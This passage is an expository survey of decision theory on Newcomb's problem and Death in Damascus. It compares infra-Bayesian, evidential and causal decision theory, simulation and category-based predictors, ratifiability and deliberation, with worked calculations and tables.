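The contradictory pairs cannot happen, and giving them infinite reward keeps them from affecting the agent's choice. The agent judges each policy by its lowest entry, and an infinite entry is never the lowest.

Giving infinite reward for departing from the expected policy fails if you can randomise. If you toss a fair coin to decide, you have a 1/2 probability of departing from whichever policy the environment expects, so your expected reward is infinite in both environments and tossing the coin appears better than one-boxing. Diffractor and Kosoy therefore allowed only deterministic policies. They treated a coin toss as a deterministic decision to consult a randomising device that is part of the environment.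 This also lets a modeller describe a device that is biased or that the predictor can read.

They also considered a finite Nirvana that gives the maximum reward of 1 in every later round. This makes the mathematics cleaner but works for fewer problems. If a wrong forecast would be revealed only with a tiny probability or in the distant future, the finite bonus may be too small to rule out the environment that makes the forecast.

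A supra-POMDP removes the need for the extra state by letting probability vanish. An act that contradicts the prediction has no next state, and the vanished probability adds no loss in this round or any later one. This has the same effect on your total as the finite Nirvana, since a reward of 1 forever is a loss of 0 forever. The method no longer needs an infinite reward, but it has the same weakness as the finite version, and that weakness matters in problems where you observe something before choosing.

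Diffractor later found a less arbitrary way to derive the trick. You can start with a belief about complete histories of the world, seen from outside, each of which includes your own behaviour. To find out what would happen if you followed a certain policy, you update on the event that you follow it. Infra-Bayesian updating then produces the state of maximum reward, so you don't have to add it by hand.

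### An agent that plays for $10

Aryal and colleagues wrote a program that makes decisions this way and tested it on Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent picks a probability *p* of one-boxing. The predictor has an accuracy *α* between 0.5 and 1, reads *p*, and forecasts one-boxing with probability

*q* = *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*)

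At *α* = 1 this gives *q* = *p*, so the forecast is an independent draw from the agent's policy. At *α* = 0.5, *q* is 0.5 whatever the agent does.

The threshold follows in two steps. The opaque box is worth 10*q* on average, and the agent gets the extra $1 whenever it two-boxes, so the value of a policy is

V(*p*) = 10*q* + (1 − *p*)

Substituting for *q* makes V linear in *p*, with slope 10(2*α* − 1) − 1 = 20*α* − 11. The agent should always one-box if *α* is above 0.55, where the slope is positive, and always two-box if *α* is below 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy is worth $5.50.

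| Accuracy *α* | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 0.9 | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

The program calculated the value of each policy on a grid, chose the best one and drew its act from that policy. In averages over 1,000 episodes, it consistently chose the optimal policy on each side of the threshold and earned the corresponding reward.

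Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and they note that this left it nothing to learn. The 1,000 episodes therefore check that the agent chooses correctly when it already knows the problem, but they don't show that it could learn from its winnings that there was a predictor.

The experiment doesn't test the worst-case rule either. Since the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy, each policy had only one possible expected value, which was therefore also its worst. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes "for the correct reason", whereas EDT one-boxes without modelling the causal structure. This difference is hard to see in the calculation, which uses no structure except the dependence of *q* on *p* and gives the same values as EDT for always one-boxing and always two-boxing.

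### What the worst-case rule adds

IBDT combines a cautious rule with a model in which the forecast depends on your policy. The table separates the two by pairing each rule with each model, using the original prizes. The right-hand column has a perfect predictor.

| | Forecast does not depend on your policy | Forecast matches your policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Two-box, for a gain of $1,000 | One-box, for $1,000,000 against $1,000 |
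| Worst case | Two-box, for $1,000 against $0 | One-box, for $1,000,000 against $1,000 |

The recommendation depends on the model, not the decision rule. A Bayesian who scores whole policies and accepts that the forecast matches the policy one-boxes without considering worst cases.

The worst-case rule does serve a technical purpose in the supra-POMDP. The model leaves the forecast open at the start, and taking the maximum loss selects the forecast from which no probability has disappeared. Averaging over forecasts could give the wrong answer. Suppose you began with a probability of 0.9995 that the predictor expected one-boxing, and used the stretched loss scale. If you one-box, 0.9995 of the probability survives with a loss of about 0.001, for a total of about 0.001. If you two-box, only 0.0005 survives, with a loss of 0.999, for a total of about 0.0005. Two-boxing looks better because nearly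 all of its loss has vanished. EDT avoids this by rescaling the surviving probability to 1, and IBDT by taking the maximum.

An optimistic rule can also give the same answer if it judges each policy by its best case and assigns contradictory pairs a reward of minus infinity. One-boxing then has a best case of $1,000,000 and two-boxing a best case of $1,000. Kosoy has agreed that this reversed version works for Newcomb's problem. Contradictions need a penalty under a best-case rule and a bonus under a worst-case rule. If a worst-case rule assigns them minus infinity instead, both policies score minus infinity and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

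Kosoy prefers the worst case because it comes with a guarantee. If the true environment satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn those hypotheses, then in the long run it gets at least the reward that hypothesis guarantees. Optimism provides no similar lower bound. The guarantee is most useful when something remains unknown even after the agent's policy is fixed, such as the exact accuracy of a predictor when only a range is known. The standard problem has no such unknown.

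### Getting out what you put in

One objection is that the method returns what the modeller put in. If the modeller assigns infinite reward to the contradictory pairs only so that the worst-case rule will skip them, they could be crossed out by hand instead. That would leave one pair worth $1,000,000 and another worth $1,000, and choosing between them doesn't require a new theory of probability.

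Vanishing probability makes the step tidier, and Diffractor's derivation makes it less arbitrary, but neither establishes that the forecast must match the policy. The modeller takes that assumption from the description of the problem. A two-boxer who thinks the contents are fixed whatever you do would write the model in the left-hand column above, and applying the same worst-case rule to it would lead to two-boxing. The formalism therefore cannot settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers.

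IBDT also has no advantage over EDT here. An EDT agent who assigns zero probability to a wrong forecast compares the same two pairs and makes the same choice. Kosoy acknowledged on AXRP that EDT one-boxes. She argues against EDT using other problems, including some in which you learn something before you act. In those problems, IBDT still evaluates your whole policy, while EDT evaluates only the acts available to you given what you have seen.

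The objection applies to some extent to every decision theory. EDT needs someone to supply the conditional probabilities, and CDT needs someone to say what causes what. Kosoy builds on this point in her reply, saying that EDT and CDT are too simple to be the right comparison because both leave out learning. They assume that the agent already knows how the world works, in whatever form the theory requires. She would instead put a learning agent through many rounds of a Newcomb-type game and see whether its reward approaches that of the best policy. Classical reinforcement learners fail in some of these games. She says an infra-Bayesian learner provably succeeds in every such game that satisfies pseudocausality, a condition that the standard Newcomb problem meets.

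This is a good reply because it reduces what the modeller has to build in. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, an infra-Bayesian learner has a prior over many hypotheses, each a set of distributions. "The forecast matches my policy" could be one of them, alongside "the opaque box is always empty" and "the box is full on every second round". The modeller still has to include the right hypothesis, but the agent has to learn from experience that it holds.

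Kosoy conceded that a classical learner also succeeds in the original Newcomb problem, so that problem cannot distinguish it from an infra-Bayesian learner. If the forecasts track the learner's acts, the learner only has to try each act a few times to see that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The learners Bell and colleagues studied end up two-boxing because the predictor samples its forecast from the learner's policy, independently of the act the learner takes.

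Kosoy also described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a standard for a learner to meet, not yet a concrete algorithm. An agent could meet the standard by blindly trying whole policies until it found the best one, but she thinks this misses the point, which is to exploit regularities in the environment. Aryal and colleagues built a concrete program, but it already knew how the predictor worked when their Newcomb experiment began, so it did not face the test Kosoy proposes.

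## When you know how the prediction is made

Two predictors with the same accuracy can work in different ways. One might look up where people were born and what they studied, while another might simulate each person's thoughts in detail. Neal argues that you should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistics about people like you, and only the opaque box if it simulates you. He thinks CDT gives the right answer in both cases.

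### Forecasting from categories

Neal's realistic predictor sorts people into categories, such as those who were born in North America, are under 180 cm tall and have never taken a philosophy course. Habits and tastes vary between such groups, so one-boxing rates almost certainly do too. The predictor finds out how large each category is and what fraction of its members one-box. For each category, it then picks the probability with which it will forecast one-boxing.

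Suppose 80% of people belong to category A, where 5% one-box, and 20% belong to category B, where 55% one-box. Out of 1,000 people, 150 one-box (40 in A and 110 in B) and 850 two-box (760 in A and 90 in B). If the predictor always predicts the more common act in a person's category, it correctly predicts about 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. It can be equally accurate for both groups by predicting one-boxing for everyone in B and for a random 13.9% of A. It then correctly predicts about 77% of each group, which is the highest equal accuracy possible using only these categories.

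In Neal's example with three categories, the predictor reaches 70.7% accuracy. In another example, only 10% of people belong to a category in which anyone one-boxes, and 40% of the people in that category do. The predictor can then reach 94.1% accuracy by predicting one-boxing for nearly everyone in the category, even though most of them two-box. All of these figures are far above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT starts to one-box.

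The predictor would have to deceive some people to collect the one-boxing rates. People's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they do with real money, so the predictor would have to convince a sample of people that it already had a certain accuracy, then watch what they chose. If their choices didn't allow that accuracy, it would try again with a lower figure until the claim came true. A little evidence suggests that people are predictable enough for this. Shafir and Tversky went back to the 40 people who had faced their fictitious program and found a simple rule, based on earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

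### What your choice tells you about the box

In a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), which Neal discusses, a predictor on a game show is right 99% of the time. A philosophy graduate student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student, and she knows that nearly all of them two-box. She can work out that the box is empty before she chooses, so taking both is also the right choice under EDT, although the story seems meant to make her look foolish.

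If she had just started the course and had no idea what other students thought, she could treat her own choice as a sign of what philosophy students tend to do, and so of what the predictor expected. But if she had been a military intelligence officer, she might doubt that she was typical.

The same thing happens with categories A and B. The table assumes that you know the predictor's rule.

| What you know about yourself | Chance of a full box if you one-box | Chance if you two-box | EDT |
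|---|---|---|---|
| You are in A | 0.139 | 0.139 | Two-box |
| You are in B | 1 | 1 | Two-box |
| Nothing about your category | 0.770 | 0.230 | One-box |

In the last row, your act is evidence about your category. Of the 150 one-boxers, 110 are in B, so if you one-box, you are probably in B and the box is probably full. If you two-box, you are probably in A. You don't need to know the rule, because the overall accuracy gives the same two probabilities.

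Often you would know your category but not how its members tend to choose. Neal calculates how likely you should then think it is that a predictor with 70% accuracy is right about you, assuming you start out thinking that any one-boxing rate is equally likely. If there are two categories of equal size, the probability is still 0.7. If the sizes are 80% and 20%, it is 0.717 in the larger category and 0.631 in the smaller. Private facts, such as getting a headache while you deliberate, also change this probability. If the categories are equal in size and you have a trait that only 20% of people share, it falls to about 0.56.

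EDT and CDT can still disagree despite these departures. Neal requires the predictor's accuracy to apply to you whichever act you choose, but EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher if you one-box than if you two-box. In the most extreme case he tabulates, where you belong to a small category and have strong views about how people choose, that probability is 0.769 if you one-box and 0.713 if you two-box. Neal would not count this as a proper Newcomb problem, but EDT still recommends one-boxing and CDT still recommends two-boxing.

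### A predictor with more data than you

Your act is stronger evidence about what is in the box when the predictor knows more about you than you do. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, derives the exact relation for a predictor that starts from the same prior as you, has all your data and possibly more, and applies Bayes' rule. The predictor calculates a probability *ω* that you will one-box, then fills the box with that probability.

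You don't know *ω*, but you have your own probability *p* that you will one-box. This must lie strictly between 0 and 1, since otherwise one of the two acts has no conditional expectation. Because the predictor has all your data, *p* is the average of the values that *ω* might take. Let *σ*² be their variance. One-boxing is more likely when *ω* is high, so your own act shifts your estimate of *ω*:

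P(full | one-box) = *p* + *σ*²/*p*

P(full | two-box) = *p* − *σ*²/(1 − *p*)

The gap between them is *σ*²/(*p*(1 − *p*)). One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation if this gap exceeds the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 here. This is EDT's usual threshold, but the gap is calculated from what the predictor knows.

Suppose you are evenly undecided between one-boxing and two-boxing. If you think the predictor's extra data will move its estimate to 0.4 or 0.6, with equal chances, then *σ*² is 0.01 and the gap is 0.04, so one-boxing is better. If the data will only move the estimate to 0.49 or 0.51, the gap is 0.0004 and two-boxing is better. If the predictor has no extra data, *σ*² is 0 and two-boxing is always better. Hoang leaves open what happens when you and the predictor each know something the other doesn't, which is probably the usual situation.

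### The argument for two-boxing against statistics

If you don't know your category, EDT and CDT disagree about a predictor that somebody could actually build. Neal sides with CDT and argues from the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Susan enjoys smoking, and almost everyone says that she should smoke. Followers of EDT can accept this because she already knows from her desire that she probably has the lesion, much as in Eells's metatickle argument.

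Neal changes the story to block that explanation. Everyone now wants to smoke and knows the facts, but people with the lesion tend to reason by a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Susan's desire to smoke is therefore no longer evidence that she has the lesion, but her decision to smoke would be, so EDT seems to recommend that she abstain. Neal thinks she should still smoke, since abstaining would not remove the lesion.

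He then moves to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto. If most of them would one-box, it fills everyone's box, and otherwise it leaves every box empty. You know that 80% of Torontonians would make the same choice, but not which choice. If you consider yourself typical and started out giving the two possibilities equal odds, then the probability of a full box given that you one-box is:

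(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The probability that the opaque box is full is 0.8 given that you one-box and 0.2 given that you two-box, so EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But one-boxers in Toronto can't use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against two-boxers there, because either everyone's box is full or nobody's is, and the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more.

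The taunt applies again if you pool the results from many cities, half of which have one-boxing majorities. One-boxers then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live where the boxes are full. Neal responds to a similar example by saying that you don't control which group you belong to.

Neal's last step is the standard problem, set in a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because it has seen the church rolls or the library records. You don't know what information it uses or how that information relates to your reasoning. Neal argues that if you did know, you would clearly take both boxes, whatever the explanation was, so you should also take both when you don't know.

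Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, rejects this kind of inference. He was replying to John Pollock, who imagined that a gene explained both the choices and the forecasts. Pollock argued that you would two-box whatever a genetic test showed, so you should two-box without taking it. Ahmed answers that deciding before the test and deciding after it are different problems. Your act is evidence about the box only before the test, so one-boxing can be right before it and two-boxing right after. Assuming that only causal influence matters would beg the question against EDT.

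This is a strong reply, because the claim that two-boxing is better under every causal explanation is the dominance argument with explanations in place of box contents. Followers of EDT already deny that dominance applies when an act changes the probabilities of the states. Neal's examples make the causal intuition more vivid and show that the dispute doesn't depend on science fiction, but they add no new premise for someone who wasn't already persuaded by dominance.

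Neal also suggests that EDT would have Susan pay to find out whether she has the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which he calls clearly irrational. In Newcomb's problem, EDT can instead recommend refusing information. Suppose Pollock's test costs $500, both gene variants are equally common and the predictor is 90% accurate. A follower of EDT values one-boxing without the test at $900,000. She values taking the test and then both boxes at $500,500, assuming that the decision to take the test is not itself evidence about the gene. A causalist can fairly object that she would refuse the test even if it were free, because the result would end the correlation that makes one-boxing attractive.

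### A predictor that simulates you

Neal argues that an accuracy like 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of your thoughts, since your choice might depend on which memory you recall or whether your pencil breaks. He also assumes functionalism, the view that a system has a mind if it works the way a mind does. A good enough simulation of you would then be conscious, with thoughts like yours, so while you deliberate you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulation.

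If you are real, taking both boxes gains you $1,000. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. Suppose you give each possibility a probability of 1/2, and you want the real participant to get the money even if you are the simulation. The table shows the real participant's average payoff over the two possibilities.

| | The other version one-boxes | The other version two-boxes |
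|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $500,500 |
| You two-box | $500,500 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is better by 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500 in both columns. Dominance now favours one-boxing, and so does CDT.

CDT can recommend one-boxing even when the probability *s* of being the simulation is much lower than 1/2. It does so when *s* × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − *s*) × 1,000, or *s* > 1/1001. Weber's game had almost the same threshold for the probability that the predictor moves last. In both cases, a causalist should one-box because there is a small chance that her choice still affects the box.

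The argument gives a simulated person no reason to one-box if she cares only about her own future, since the predictor will presumably switch her off soon afterwards. Neal doubts that someone who can't tell whether she is real can coherently have this attitude. The argument also fails for someone who rejects functionalism, because she can be certain that she is real, and under CDT she should then two-box. You could also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because you are supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Neal grants that this reading is legitimate, but says it would make a near-perfect predictor of human choices impossible. He treats the case of a program on a digital computer, which would be easy to copy and run in advance, as a different problem.

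### When three simulations vote

A predictor with unreliable simulations might run several and go with the majority. Neal considers three, and assumes that you and all the simulations one-box with the same probability *p*. A majority of the simulations then one-box with probability

*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

and the real participant's average payoff is 1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is about 0.99983, where it comes to $1,000,000.08.

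You gain the extra eight cents because the prediction follows the majority of the three simulations, so it doesn't change if only one of them two-boxes. If you two-box about once in 6,000 times, the $1,000 from the transparent box is worth about 17 cents on average. You lose the million only if at least two simulations two-box, which happens about once in 12 million times and costs you about 8 cents on average.

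A causalist who is deliberating can arrive at the same policy. With three simulations and one real participant, she has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, but then her act matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). She is indifferent between the acts when

3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 = 1/4 × 1,000

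and *p* ≈ 0.99983 solves this equation. It is therefore a ratifiable policy, meaning that it uses only acts that are best given that she is following it.

Always two-boxing is also ratifiable. If everyone does it, a single simulation that one-boxed would be outvoted, so two-boxing is best for each of them and the real participant gets $1,000. The equation's second solution, *p* ≈ 0.00017, is ratifiable too, even though it earns $999.92 on average, the lowest of any policy.

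### Whether CDT can always recover the best policy

Cooper and colleagues ask whether suitable beliefs about being a simulation can always lead CDT to the policy that would have been best to commit to in advance. They begin with a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates you and acts on the result. This makes it 75% accurate overall.

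This resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. When she wakes, she has to say how likely heads is. Halfers say 1/2 and thirders say 1/3. In the coin-tossing version of Newcomb's problem, a halfer gives herself a 1/4 chance of being a simulation and a thirder gives herself 1/3. CDT recommends one-boxing on either view, because its expected payoff is higher by $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder.

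Their general results concern the function that gives the predictor's behaviour for each policy you might have.

- If the predictor's behaviour could result from sampling your acts a fixed number of times and applying a rule to the samples, then every best advance policy is ratifiable for a thirder. Mathematically, the function has to be a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients.
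- If the function is only known to be continuous, models with more and more samples approximate it ever more closely. Some ratifiable policies of these models converge to the best policies of the original problem.
- If the function is differentiable, they can assign beliefs that make the best policies ratifiable without building a complete model of simulations.
- If the function has jumps, there are problems in which no reasonable theory of such beliefs always allows the best policy. Nozick's rule against randomising produces such a jump.

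These results show only that CDT permits the best policy. With three simulations, it also permits the worst one, so a causalist needs a further rule to choose between them. For a related problem, Neal suggests choosing the stable policy with the highest expected utility.

Cooper and colleagues also judge policies as EDT does, by conditioning on having them. A causalist who commits in advance may disagree about which policy is best. For example, if the predictor bases its forecast on your DNA at birth, no later commitment can affect that forecast, so CDT recommends two-boxing even when you commit in advance.

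It is harder to say whether you should hold these beliefs when the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might identify with a forecast simply because it is sure to match what you do. This is hard to accept for a predictor that reads library records. Nobody in the records is deliberating about boxes, so you couldn't turn out to be anyone in them.

### A game with one player

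Game theory can represent a simulating predictor without settling whether simulations are conscious. *How to formalize predictors* proposes that the predictor samples your decision, and then replaces the predictor with extra decision points of your own. An information set is a group of decision points that a player can't tell apart, so her strategy has to be the same at each of them. Newcomb's problem becomes a game for one player, with two decision points in the same information set:

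1. At the first, you choose one box or two. If you choose one, $1,000,000 goes into the opaque box. If you choose two, it stays empty.
2. At the second, you choose again without remembering the first choice, and you receive whatever is in the boxes you take.

Game theorists call this imperfect recall. If you one-box with probability *p* at each point, your average payoff is 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which is highest if you always one-box. With three simulations there are four decision points, and the coin-tossing predictor adds a chance move at the start. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that the best advance strategy in one-player games like these is always ratifiable for a thirder. Cooper and colleagues extend their result.

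The method suits predictors that sample your decision. The post sets aside predictors that learn your exact probabilities, because there may be no best policy against them. A commenter replied that a decision theory can still rank the available options.

A predictor that uses categories never samples your decision, so it has to be modeled with a different game. Chance determines your category and the predictor's forecast, and then you choose without seeing either. Two-boxing dominates in that game. If you don't know your category, you will still find that your act is correlated with the forecast, but your strategy doesn't affect the forecast.

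### What each framework has to know

| Framework | What it needs to know | Categories, yours unknown | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | The chance of a full box given each act and everything else you know | One-box | One-box |
| CDT | What your act can cause, including the chance that you are the simulation | Two-box | One-box |
| Game theory | Who moves when, and which decision points the player can't tell apart | Two-box | One-box |
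| IBDT | How outcomes depend on your policy, or limits on how they can | Two-box, if changing your policy would not change the forecast | One-box |

EDT requires the least information about how the predictor works. Once you have the two conditional probabilities, it makes no difference whether the prediction is based on a gene, a questionnaire or a simulation. But learning about the mechanism can change those probabilities, as the philosophy student found.

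CDT needs a causal model, but a very rough one is often enough. If you know that your act can't influence the forecasts, you don't need to know whether religion or bowling explains them. Aryal and colleagues say that neither EDT nor CDT accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. That seems unfair to CDT, which represents the structure correctly in the category case and can also do so in the simulation case if you include the possibility that you are the simulation.

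A modeller using IBDT needs to know more than the predictor's accuracy. In Aryal and colleagues' model, a predictor with 75% accuracy forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.5*p* + 0.25, as the coin-tossing predictor does. A predictor that uses categories could also be right 75% of the time, but its forecast would stay the same if you alone changed *p*. The modeller therefore has to know whether the forecast responds to your policy or only correlates with it. If the modeller can't fully specify this relationship but can rule out some possibilities, IBDT evaluates each policy by its worst outcome across the remaining possibilities.

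## A predictor who wants you to lose

Newcomb's predictor gains nothing when you lose, but in Death in Damascus you lose whenever the predictor is right. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) takes the story from an old tale that W. Somerset Maugham had retold in a play. A man runs into Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him the next day. The man rides to Aleppo overnight, but Death comes to his door there and explains that their appointment was always in Aleppo.

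Gibbard and Harper turned this into a decision problem by giving Death an appointment book. The book names one of two cities, chosen using highly reliable predictions made weeks in advance. You die if and only if you are in that city tomorrow. The entry is already written, and you cannot change it.

### Advice that changes when you take it

Count survival as 10 and death as 0, and suppose that the predictions are 90% accurate. Let *a* be your own probability that you will go to Aleppo. The book then names Aleppo with probability 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*). CDT holds the entry fixed and values the two cities as follows:

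U(Aleppo) = 9 − 8*a*

U(Damascus) = 1 + 8*a*

If you are 80% sure you will stay in Damascus, Aleppo is worth 7.4 and Damascus 2.6, so under CDT you should leave. But once you expect to leave, you have reason to think the book lists Aleppo. At *a* = 0.9, Aleppo is worth 1.8 and Damascus 8.2, so under CDT you should stay. Whichever city you settle on, the other has the higher expected value. Newcomb's problem doesn't have this instability, because two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead whatever you expect to do.

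EDT is indifferent between the two cities. You survive with probability 0.1 whether you go to Aleppo or stay, so each choice has an expected value of 1. If the journey cost any money, EDT would recommend staying.

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, says that CDT "forbids your prediction" here. He counts that as a fault, because a prohibition shouldn't lapse just because you violate it. But he also thinks CDT gets something right that indifference between the cities misses. If you saw a friend set out for Aleppo and knew Death was waiting there, you would think her choice of city mattered, and you would want her to turn back. A follower of EDT can accept this and answer that the friend has to choose without knowing what you know.

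*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses unstable problems like this one to argue for functional decision theory. Under this theory, you choose as if you controlled the output of your decision procedure wherever it runs, including in other agents.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

Many causalists respond that your beliefs about what you will do are evidence about the book, so you should keep updating those beliefs and recalculating until they settle, rather than act on the first calculation. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, applies Skyrms's model of deliberation to Death in Damascus, using CDT's values. Under a rule that "seeks the good", you become more inclined towards an act exactly when it looks better than the status quo, which is the average value of your options weighted by how likely you currently think you are to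 take each.

When *a* is below 1/2, Aleppo looks better and *a* rises, and when it is above 1/2, *a* falls. It settles at *a* = 1/2, where each city is worth 5. If you revise your beliefs continuously, you approach this point smoothly. If you revise them in jumps, you may swing back and forth first, but you will still get there if the jumps shrink over time. Armendt's reason for deliberating this way is that a rational choice should use all the relevant beliefs you have when you make it. On this view, CDT's advice was never contradictory, because it differed only between people with different beliefs.

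You still have to be in one city or the other tomorrow. Frank Arntzenius treats the resting point as your decision, a "mixed" decision that gives both cities equal weight. The philosopher James Joyce holds that once you reach it, you may pick either city, as you would with any tie. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that the mixed-decision proposal often depends on miscalculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

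Ratificationists also arrive at 1/2, but for a different reason. They require a choice to be best given that you are making it, and neither city meets that condition. Harper argued in 1986 that tossing a fair coin to choose between them does, because both cities are then equally good. His 1/2 is the probability with which you choose each city, whereas Arntzenius and Joyce use the number to describe your state of mind.

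Harper's solution depends on Death leaving coin-tossers alone. Paul Weirich had already described a Death who learns that you randomised and hunts you down wherever you are, in which case no option is ratifiable. Schwarz raises a similar difficulty for deliberation. Suppose that Death is right only 60% of the time, but his sister kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. It seems better to simply pick a city, which gives you a 40% chance of survival, than to deliberate until you are unsure and certain to die, even though neither city is ratifiable.

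### When a coin protects you

The policies are easier to tell apart in Bell and colleagues' asymmetric version, because being caught in Aleppo still has a payoff of 5, half the payoff for escaping.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| You stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| You go to Aleppo | 10 | 5 |

In this version Death's forecast is an independent draw from your policy, so if you go to Aleppo with probability *a*, Death also goes there with probability *a*. Going to Aleppo is then worth 5*a* + 10(1 − *a*), or 10 − 5*a*, and staying in Damascus is worth 10*a*. These are equal at *a* = 2/3, where each is worth 20/3 (about 6.67). At any other value of *a*, your policy gives positive probability to the worse act, so only *a* = 2/3 is ratifiable.

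It is also the best policy to have. Your average payoff is

V(*a*) = *a*(10 − 5*a*) + (1 − *a*)10*a* = 20*a* − 15*a*²

which has its maximum at *a* = 2/3, where V is again 20/3. In Newcomb's problem with the same kind of predictor, by contrast, the ratifiable policy is to two-box and the best policy is to one-box.

The ratifiable policy and the best policy coincide here because both ways of escaping pay the same. Raising *a* affects your expected payoff in two ways, by changing what you do and by changing what Death does. Ratifiability depends only on the first effect, while the best policy depends on both. With equal payoffs for escaping, both effects are zero at the same value of *a*. If escaping to Aleppo paid 8 instead of 10, you would go there with probability 8/13 under the ratifiable policy and 9/13 under the best policy.

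So far Death has only imitated you. Suppose instead that he wants to minimize your payoff and knows your policy but not how your coin will land. You average 10 − 5*a* if he waits in Aleppo and 10*a* if he waits in Damascus, so he picks whichever is lower. Under maximin, you maximize the lower average by again going to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which gives you an average of 20/3.

This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many acts, the commitment solution and the Nash equilibrium guarantee you the same average payoff, so you lose nothing if Death finds out your policy before he moves. Bell and colleagues note that only a maximin policy can be ratifiable against an opponent who sees your policy and makes his best response.

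A predictor that foresees what you actually do, including how your coin lands, is much more dangerous, because Death is then always in your city and your average is 5*a*.

| Your policy | Death draws from your policy | Death knows your policy and picks the worse city for you | Death foresees your act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Damascus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 6.25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Aleppo with probability 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
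| Always Aleppo | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Randomising gives you no protection in the last column, and here it lowers your expected payoff because it sometimes puts you in Damascus. A game theorist would say that Death moves after seeing your act. Maximin then compares the acts and picks Aleppo, which guarantees 5. EDT also picks Aleppo, because 5 is more than 0.

Deliberational CDT does worse against this predictor. It still settles at *a* = 2/3, where it values each city at 6.67, although someone in that state will receive only 3.33 on average. Each value is what that city would bring if Death's location stayed fixed. But Death is always in the city you choose, so you never get the benefit of avoiding him.

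### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) uses this gap to construct a counterexample to CDT. It adds a merchant to the symmetric problem who, for a small fee, will toss a coin for you. Death is very good at predicting what you will decide, but he can't predict the coin, so tossing it raises your chance of survival from almost nothing to a half.

Lu explains in *On Dicing with Death* why a CDT agent refuses to pay for the coin. Let *x* be your probability that Death is in Aleppo. Going there is worth 10(1 − *x*), staying in Damascus is worth 10*x*, and the coin is worth 5 minus the fee whatever *x* is. The first two values sum to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the coin is never the best option. An EDT agent values each city at close to 0 and the coin at 5 minus the fee, so it pays for the coin.

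Schwarz replies in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. He points out that a causalist who deliberates properly ends up undecided between the two cities, and that something in her then has to break the tie. From her point of view, this works like a coin of her own. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee how the tie breaks but not how the merchant's coin lands. Schwarz goes through all four combinations, with *f* for the fee:

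| What Death can foresee | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − *f* |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only (Ahmed's case) | 0 | 5 − *f* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the top two rows and EDT in the third. Schwarz argues that the 0 in Ahmed's case is a mistake, because CDT doesn't recommend indecision there. If Death can foresee how your indecision will end, being undecided is worth 0, and every definite option looks better. But no definite option is stable either, so CDT permits neither indecision nor any definite option. For example, if you are sure that you will toss the coin, Death's location is independent of where you end up, and going straight to Aleppo gives you the same chance of avoiding Death without the fee.

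Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. Suppose the merchant wants your arms in exchange for the coin. As soon as you are confident that you will make the trade, you can see a way to keep your arms with the same chance of survival. He suggests that decision theory may give no answer in such cases, or that it needs an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. One such rule would rank them by their value to someone who has settled on them, which would favour the coin.

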